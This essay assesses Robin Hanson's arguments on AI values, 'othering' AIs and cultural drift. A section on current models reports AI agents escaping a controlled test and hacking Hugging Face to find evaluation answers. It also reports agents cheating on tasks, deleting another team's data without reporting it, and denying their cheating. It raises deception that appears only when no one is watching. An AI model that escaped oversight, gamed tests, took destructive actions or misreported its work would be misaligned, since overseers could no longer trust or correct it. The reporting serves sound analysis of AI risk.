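Hanson's evidence is that certain opinions go together. People who feel more partial to humans tend to expect human values to change slowly and within limits. They credit today's peace to goodwill more than to law and competition. They expect AIs to be more alien, selfish and deceptive, and better at plotting together. He says these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality caused them.

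They are less puzzling if the opinions support one another. Someone who thinks that training gives developers poor control over an AI's goals will expect AIs to be stranger, to deceive more and to drift further, and may feel partial to humans as a result. Hanson says that causation runs both ways. Researchers would have to separate the two explanations by measuring partiality before people form views about AI, or by changing people's factual beliefs and seeing whether the partiality fades.

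Hanson's *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* (2023) builds on his earlier account of how we inherited a fear of strangers. Evolution also favours creatures who help their descendants, including very different ones. But few of our ancestors could do much for anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so we inherited no general fondness for distant descendants. Hanson concludes that we misapply our wariness to AIs, which he calls our "mind children". A reader replied that humans also evolved to fear predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that we would be right to fear AIs if they behaved like those.

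The reader's point holds for any explanation of this kind. People may have evolved to fear snakes, but some snakes are venomous. Hanson relies on the same principle in his own defence when he writes that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified by unusual styles of thought, but doesn't obviously make him wrong. His critics' fear likewise isn't mistaken just because of where it came from.

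### Does human work produce human values?

In his January 2024 essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the charge as an argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. According to the argument, both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

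Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on the second premise, because some differences do warrant fear. If Bob, unlike you, is willing to murder, you have good reason to worry when he gains power. Carlsmith also says that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears would generally care about the welfare of a happy digital mind, even though it runs on silicon. That answers the accusation that they recoil from metal minds, but it doesn't show whether AIs will be dangerous.

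Hanson defends the premise by arguing that future humans will be less like us than worriers expect, and AIs more like us. The first claim isn't reassuring by itself, because if our human descendants will be as dangerous as AIs, we have reason to fear both. The case against the extra fear of AIs therefore depends on how similar they will be to us. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks.

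Hanson expects developers to build early AIs for jobs that humans now do, and to make them comfortable for humans to work with. He therefore expects these AIs to share many of our values and habits. He compares this to raising children, who face pressure to act as if they had our values until they acquire them. Carlsmith objects that an AI could fit into the human economy without having values like ours in the ways that matter. He also shares Chalmers's doubt that law will restrain AIs much more powerful than us.

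Suppose one nurse loves her patients and another wants only a pension. They may give identical care for thirty years and differ only once the pension is safe and nobody is watching. An employer who sees only their work can't tell them apart. Hanson proposes testing for deception and watching more closely when circumstances change, as people already do with one another. This works as long as the testers can create convincing situations and still have the power to act on what they find.

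Hanson's claim also covers only a limited period. He has granted that AIs could in principle hold any values, but said that in practice their values will stay near human ones in the shorter run because of the roles AIs fill. He expects those values to keep drifting after AIs dominate the economy, with less human influence on the direction. Many worriers fear those later AIs most, so they could accept everything Hanson says about early AIs and still be afraid.

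A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed part of the charge, which is that othering a group also means imagining it as united. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one side, and AIs may not either. An AI trained to catch deception in other AIs might have no reason to join them. This is a good objection to stories in which all copies of a model conspire together. It is less reassuring if many copies share a goal, or if divided AIs harm humans while competing with one another. Another reader replied that such outcomes might look the same to us.

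Hanson (2025) returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he paraphrases them, you can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution shaped us to seek nourishing food, for example, but we invented sucralose, a sweetener without calories. They conclude that nobody can predict what powerful AIs will want, and that most of the things AIs might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would be grounds for fearing any descendants whom training or selection had changed.

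The two cases differ in how much evidence we have. Human cultures have varied enormously, but every generation so far has learned its culture with much the same kind of brain, so we have thousands of years of evidence about what people with such brains come to want. We have very little about artificial networks. Hanson replies that culture makes humans nearly as pliable as AIs. His objection becomes much stronger once people can redesign their brains, because the old evidence would no longer apply to them either.

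Readers of a repost debated whether training is really so uninformative. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sucralose was predictable, since evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things, which new substances can set off. Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way. Another reader quoted a comparison with dogs, most of which are friendly because breeders have long selected against aggression. The comparison supports Hanson as long as people control which AIs get copied, although an AI, unlike a dog, might understand what it is being selected for.

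### How current models behave at work

Hanson's remark in the Quillette essay that AIs were "not powerful enough to cause us harm" described early 2023. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models could then do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually take an expert ten years of experience. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had not deliberately planted any weaknesses.

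AI agents have also caused real harm. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents did not need to hate anyone to do this, and their shared task gave them a common purpose without any plot against humanity. Hanson's picture of owners who closely monitor their AIs did not hold in this case.

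Researchers can now partly test what AIs do in human jobs. The security startup behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

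In the results from December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although all the models faced the same tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent. Building an AI for human work doesn't guarantee that it will do the work honestly, but the low rates support Hanson's view that developers can shape behaviour a good deal when they have reason to try. Customers don't yet seem to punish cheating enough to eliminate it, since developers have released models that cheat in more than half of their runs.

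AISI found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. In *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese report on the tests, 茄子 (2026) gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

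These tests measure conduct, which is only indirect evidence of values. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive, and says that much depends on how developers train a model. An agent may cheat because training rewarded high scores, without wanting anything that would matter outside the task. An agent that rarely cheats may care about doing the job properly, or may have learned which kinds of cheating testers catch. Still, cheating may lead to other bad behavior. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

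Hanson says that AIs will be no more dangerous than human descendants. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare AIs with people, since human workers also cut corners and hide mistakes. Neither set of published rates includes humans doing the same tasks under the same supervision. Even that comparison would cover only today's people and today's AIs, working where somebody else can still check the results and switch the AI off.

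## Whether we should accept descendants with other values

If our descendants never rob or kill anyone but come to want different things than we do, should we mind? Hanson's writing on this mixes four claims that people can hold separately: that descendants will have different values, that we can't prevent this, that we shouldn't try to prevent it by controlling them, and that the result will be good.

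Hanson asserts that our descendants' values will differ from ours, which follows from his forecast of faster value change. He doesn't say that nobody can stop this. In April 2023 he worried that voters might halt AI as they had halted nuclear energy, then halt the next big change too, until progress ended. A month later he opened his post *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* by asking readers to picture a future in which people had permanently prevented any AIs that might take control. He seems to think prevention is possible but would mean giving up a great deal.

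Hanson argues against control most clearly in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 essay in Quillette. The subtitle is a call to free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". In the text, he says the "aligned" AIs his opponents demand would be eternally enslaved or mind-controlled.

Hanson has said least about whether the result will be good. On Econlib in June 2016, Caplan asked him to rate the present Earth, the age of em, and an age of em in which humans go extinct within a year, on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson protested that his personal values had no bearing on the book, then answered on a scale from the worst possible future to the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing beyond it, and a 4.9 to the same future if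 biological humans died out a year later.

So reaching the em stage adds 3 points, and the extinction of biological humans takes away a thirtieth of that gain. Hanson evidently puts most of the value of the future in civilisation continuing, and very little in biological humans remaining part of it. But a 5 is a lukewarm score. It also seems to be an average over many possible futures, since an even chance of an 8 or a 2 would give the same result. And because ems are copies of human minds, we can't infer from this rating how he would score a future of minds with alien values.

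### AIs as literal descendants

The Quillette essay argues from evolution. Hanson defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks most human "genes" have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now building AIs that express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass these on to the later AIs they help build. By this definition AIs are literally our descendants, so an instinct to fight them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

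He compares this to wanting to forbid people to leave Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so the people who live there would eventually dominate, and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson argues that it may make sense to side with your own group once both exist, but that before anyone lives in space, evolution gives us no general reason to prefer one kind of descendant to another. He sees AIs, too, as descendants, who will spread through the space of possible minds. He credits the phrase "mind children" to the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

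An instinct to fight one's descendants would tend to die out, but that isn't a reason to want anything in particular. A woman who decides to have no children makes the same mistake in evolutionary terms, yet she may have chosen well.

The argument is also a weak defence of tolerating very different values. If AIs inherit our love of friendship and liberty, they are good candidates for descendants, but accepting them takes little tolerance. If they inherit only our languages and engineering, the claim that they are our descendants is much weaker. Hanson could say that descent comes in degrees, as kinship does with distant cousins. Then our reasons to favour AIs would also come in degrees, and would be weakest for the AIs that people fear most.

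Hanson allows that people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space may have reason to oppose settling it. Most parents could make the same argument against AI, because their children and grandchildren will have to compete with it. He would answer that culture now matters more than DNA, but evolution doesn't determine which kind of inheritance a parent should care about. Some people may care most about having great-grandchildren, while others care more about whether anyone still reads Homer. *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a post Hanson wrote in May 2023, begins with the observation that most people absorb the values of their local culture and mix them with a personality they get from their genes.

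### The argument from ancestors

Hanson also points out that we are descendants ourselves, and that we stand to later people as the ancient Greeks stood to us. If we are glad that the Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like themselves, he argues, we shouldn't try to set our own descendants' values.

Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, because it judges the process by those same values. Suppose we filled the future, by mistake, with beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would be glad we hadn't controlled the future more, since that would have meant less suffering. Their gladness would give us no reason to have let this happen, just as our own gladness, by itself, gives the Greeks no reason to have left us alone.

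Carlsmith thinks we should ask what the ancestors would say after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. On one traditional view, we could persuade him otherwise by explaining why nobody is by nature another person's property, so if he had made slavery permanent, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't tell that story, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. If slavery ended because of shifts in trade and power, and Aristotle would still defend it after hearing every argument, then by his own standards Aristotle should have made slavery permanent if he could. Carlsmith concludes that Hanson seems to want us to imitate ancestors who would be horrified by us even on reflection. If we do, we can expect to be horrified by our descendants in the same way.

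This inference is a little hasty, because the cause of a change doesn't determine whether people would approve of it. In the *Politics*, Aristotle remarks that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines might have ended slavery without changing anyone's mind about it, and Aristotle might still have liked the outcome. Hanson could therefore hold that values drift for poor reasons but sometimes become values their former holders would endorse. He has mostly not used this defence. For example, he listed for Mowshowitz the things about us that past people would continue to dislike.

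A more modest argument still holds. Aristotle was confident that slavery was just, and we can't tell which of our own confident opinions are similarly wrong. That is a good reason not to make any set of values permanent, and Carlsmith agrees that people who shape the future should leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. But it is not a reason to leave values to competition or chance, since neither is especially likely to reveal our mistakes.

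### Creating a mind and altering one

Carlsmith says that if our descendants' values would otherwise drift until their world was worthless to us, even after we reflected on it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. He finds this conclusion uncomfortable. He thinks Hanson is right to notice the discomfort and to say it should extend to controlling the values of AIs.

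Part of the discomfort may come from confusing the choice of which mind to create with brainwashing or lobotomy, which alter a mind that already exists. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. You may still have been presumptuous in deciding who should exist, but that is a different complaint.

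AI training doesn't fit either case neatly. Carlsmith notes that it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers typically train a network on an enormous amount of text, then adjust it repeatedly until it behaves as they want. If the network already has wants that matter when the adjusting begins, the developers are altering somebody, but if it doesn't, they are closer to steering the boulder. There is no accepted test for which is happening.

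No mind can choose its own starting values, because it needs some values to make the choice. Hanson's call to let AIs choose what they become therefore can't apply to their initial values, and developers who refuse to choose those values just leave them to whatever forces are already shaping them. His call makes more sense as advice about what should happen later. Parents teach their children certain values and then let them go their own way. They can take that risk partly because one grown child seldom has the power to ruin everyone else. It would be much harder to let go of an AI that had that power.

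### Cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has worried most about human descendants and values that are changing now. He uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in a culture's norms and values that selection no longer keeps adaptive. At Manifest, a 2024 event where he spoke on the subject, he said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem".

Hanson argues that humans outdid other animals because they copy one another's behaviour reliably, so useful habits accumulate. This requires enough different cultures, and bad ones must fail often enough to keep up with changes in the world and in the cultures themselves. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that an interviewer wrote after talking to Hanson, quotes his account of what went wrong. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's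 elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of wealth, health and peace. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and we make heroes of activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the new norms will help a culture last.

Hanson exempts technology and business practice, where he thinks evolution is working well. A firm can try a new way of paying its staff and go bankrupt if the idea is bad, while its competitors carry on. A couple can't so easily change the age at which the people around them expect others to marry. Norms like this improve mainly when whole cultures compete, much as some animal features change only when one species replaces another.

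Low fertility is his main sign that something is wrong. *Robin D. Hanson*, his university biography, describes cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in births. He thinks differences in fertility are also the main pressure still acting on cultures, and they take centuries to have much effect. Hanson says the Amish and Mennonites double every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 people would number

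400,000 × 2^10 ≈ 410 million

after two centuries. As with his argument about subsistence, this works only if the children stay and keep the group's habits.

Hanson expects population to fall and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years. Our civilisation would then decline as Rome's did, and descendants of groups such as the Amish and strictly observant Haredi Jews would spend centuries building another. The forecast about innovation is the weakest part. It relies on economic models, including one by Charles Jones, who says that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd says he would worry more if the population fell to 100,000. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could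 keep innovation going, but he doubted it would arrive in time. His interviewer considered that pessimistic, and it looks more so now.

In September 2024, almost fifteen years after the dream time essay, Hanson asked how he had come so close to this idea in 2009 and still missed it. He had already seen that variety and selection had fallen and that behaviour had become less adaptive, but not that cultures were also changing faster from within. Because he was comparing our era with the distant past and the distant future, he hadn't thought about how things might get worse during the dream time itself. He also hadn't considered how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. In 2009 he treated the end of the dream time as a remote event that later people would look back on. He now fears that it could begin with a collapse in the next century or two.

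Hanson has also tried to work out which way our values are drifting. *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) tests his idea that wealth revives foragers' values, such as equality and settling problems by talk. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each change. Of the changes they could classify, 37 percent moved towards forager values between 1400 and 1726. That share rose to 59 and 65 percent in the next two centuries and 89 percent in the last century. The same models chose and scored the changes, so the numbers may partly reflect how modern writers describe history. If the numbers are roughly right, values have recently been moving in a steady direction rather than in a random walk. They don't show that this direction is maladaptive, and Hanson still has to rely on birth rates to argue that.

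### Steering culture on purpose

Hanson has looked for remedies that avoid both mass death and splitting the world into isolated groups. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* he finds only three, and calls each a long shot. A large state could adopt a very competent form of government and tie it to a goal that citizens hold sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space. He usually suggests futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Smaller groups could instead come to value their own long-term survival and reward leaders when markets predict more of it. Or capitalism could run more of life. For instance, parents might receive a share of the taxes their children will pay, and could sell that share to investors, who would then want the children to do well.

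All three require people to want something that few now want. Insular communities would supply variety, but people dislike cults. People also dislike mixing profit with childhood and marriage. The interviewer felt that no workable option was left.

In that post Hanson treated AIs and ems as a supplement at best, because they would strengthen selection without solving the rest of the problem. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. People who would never let capitalism run their families seem willing to let it run much of the world of AIs, and he thinks capitalism could make AI cultures evolve strongly enough to end drift. This could fail if people hated AIs too much, or loved them enough to protect them from capitalism as they protect humans. He had earlier recommended freeing AIs that might resent their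 position. The two proposals are compatible only if a free AI still has to earn its own living.

The selection would be harsh. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson again expects unregulated wages to fall to subsistence. Digital minds could then succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did a few centuries ago. This is much grimmer than his book, which describes ems as contented.

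Hanson's recent posts are mostly about deliberate change. Hanson (2026) began *Directed Culture Trials*, posted on 15 October, by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find new ways to drive adaptation. In a post of 26 October, he compared his ideas with those of earlier writers on deliberate culture, including the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

### Has Hanson changed his mind?

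Hanson can appear to have reversed himself. In 2023 he treated alarm at changing values as a fear to overcome. Now some changes in values alarm him, and he wants new institutions to correct them. Both views start from the same premise. He had argued that AIs pose no special problem because reason never drove human values much either. By May 2024, in a post excerpted as Lifeboat Foundation's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he was worried partly because changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason".

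Hanson's remark about Rome is especially hard to reconcile with the argument from ancestors. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, someone who had followed the Manifest talk asked from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection is working as it should if the Amish replace liberal Western culture. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that would be lost, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and its replacement by a Christian one. But if those Romans had succeeded, everyone in Europe since would have had different values. And if they were entitled to try, people who like human culture are entitled to try to stop AIs with other values from replacing it.

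The other reading is that Hanson has always judged values by whether they survive. In the 2009 essay he counted non-adaptive values among our delusions, and in the Quillette essay he appealed to what natural selection favours. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview about what kind of intelligence should follow humanity, has the same standard in its title. This standard depends on whether competition tests a new value, not on who holds it. AIs in a competitive economy pass, while a rich world culture with few children fails. This would explain how Hanson could publish *Don't Other AIs* on 25 September 2026 and *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* four days later without seeing a conflict.

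Values can survive without being good, however. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many successful societies. If Carlsmith's lovers of suffering were excellent at raising young and defending territory, they would be better adapted than kinder people who were not. Hanson has admitted that adaptive behaviour can harm life as a whole. His best argument for survival is that values do no good if nobody holds them. That makes survival necessary for a good future, but a dreadful future could also meet that requirement.

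Survival also can't be Hanson's only standard. If it were, he would have no reason to mind the Amish or the Haredim taking over. But he writes fondly of a world in which clever young people argue about big questions and sometimes change policy, and he hopes to save much of it. He told his interviewer that truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, would probably not last once innovation fell and poverty returned. The interviewer suspected that trying to save it was circular, since the wish to protect sacred values from selection is supposedly what is killing our culture.

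The circularity disappears if Hanson wants adaptiveness as a means. People who love free inquiry may have to give up something else, such as small families, so that a culture that practises free inquiry lasts. This reading fits his recent posts better than either of the simpler ones. It also brings him closer to the people he accused of othering AIs, since they want to shape their successors so that what they love will last. Hanson has written that cultural drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy. Whether that would save free inquiry depends on what those AIs value, and in 2010 he called concern about AIs' values an unhealthy obsession.
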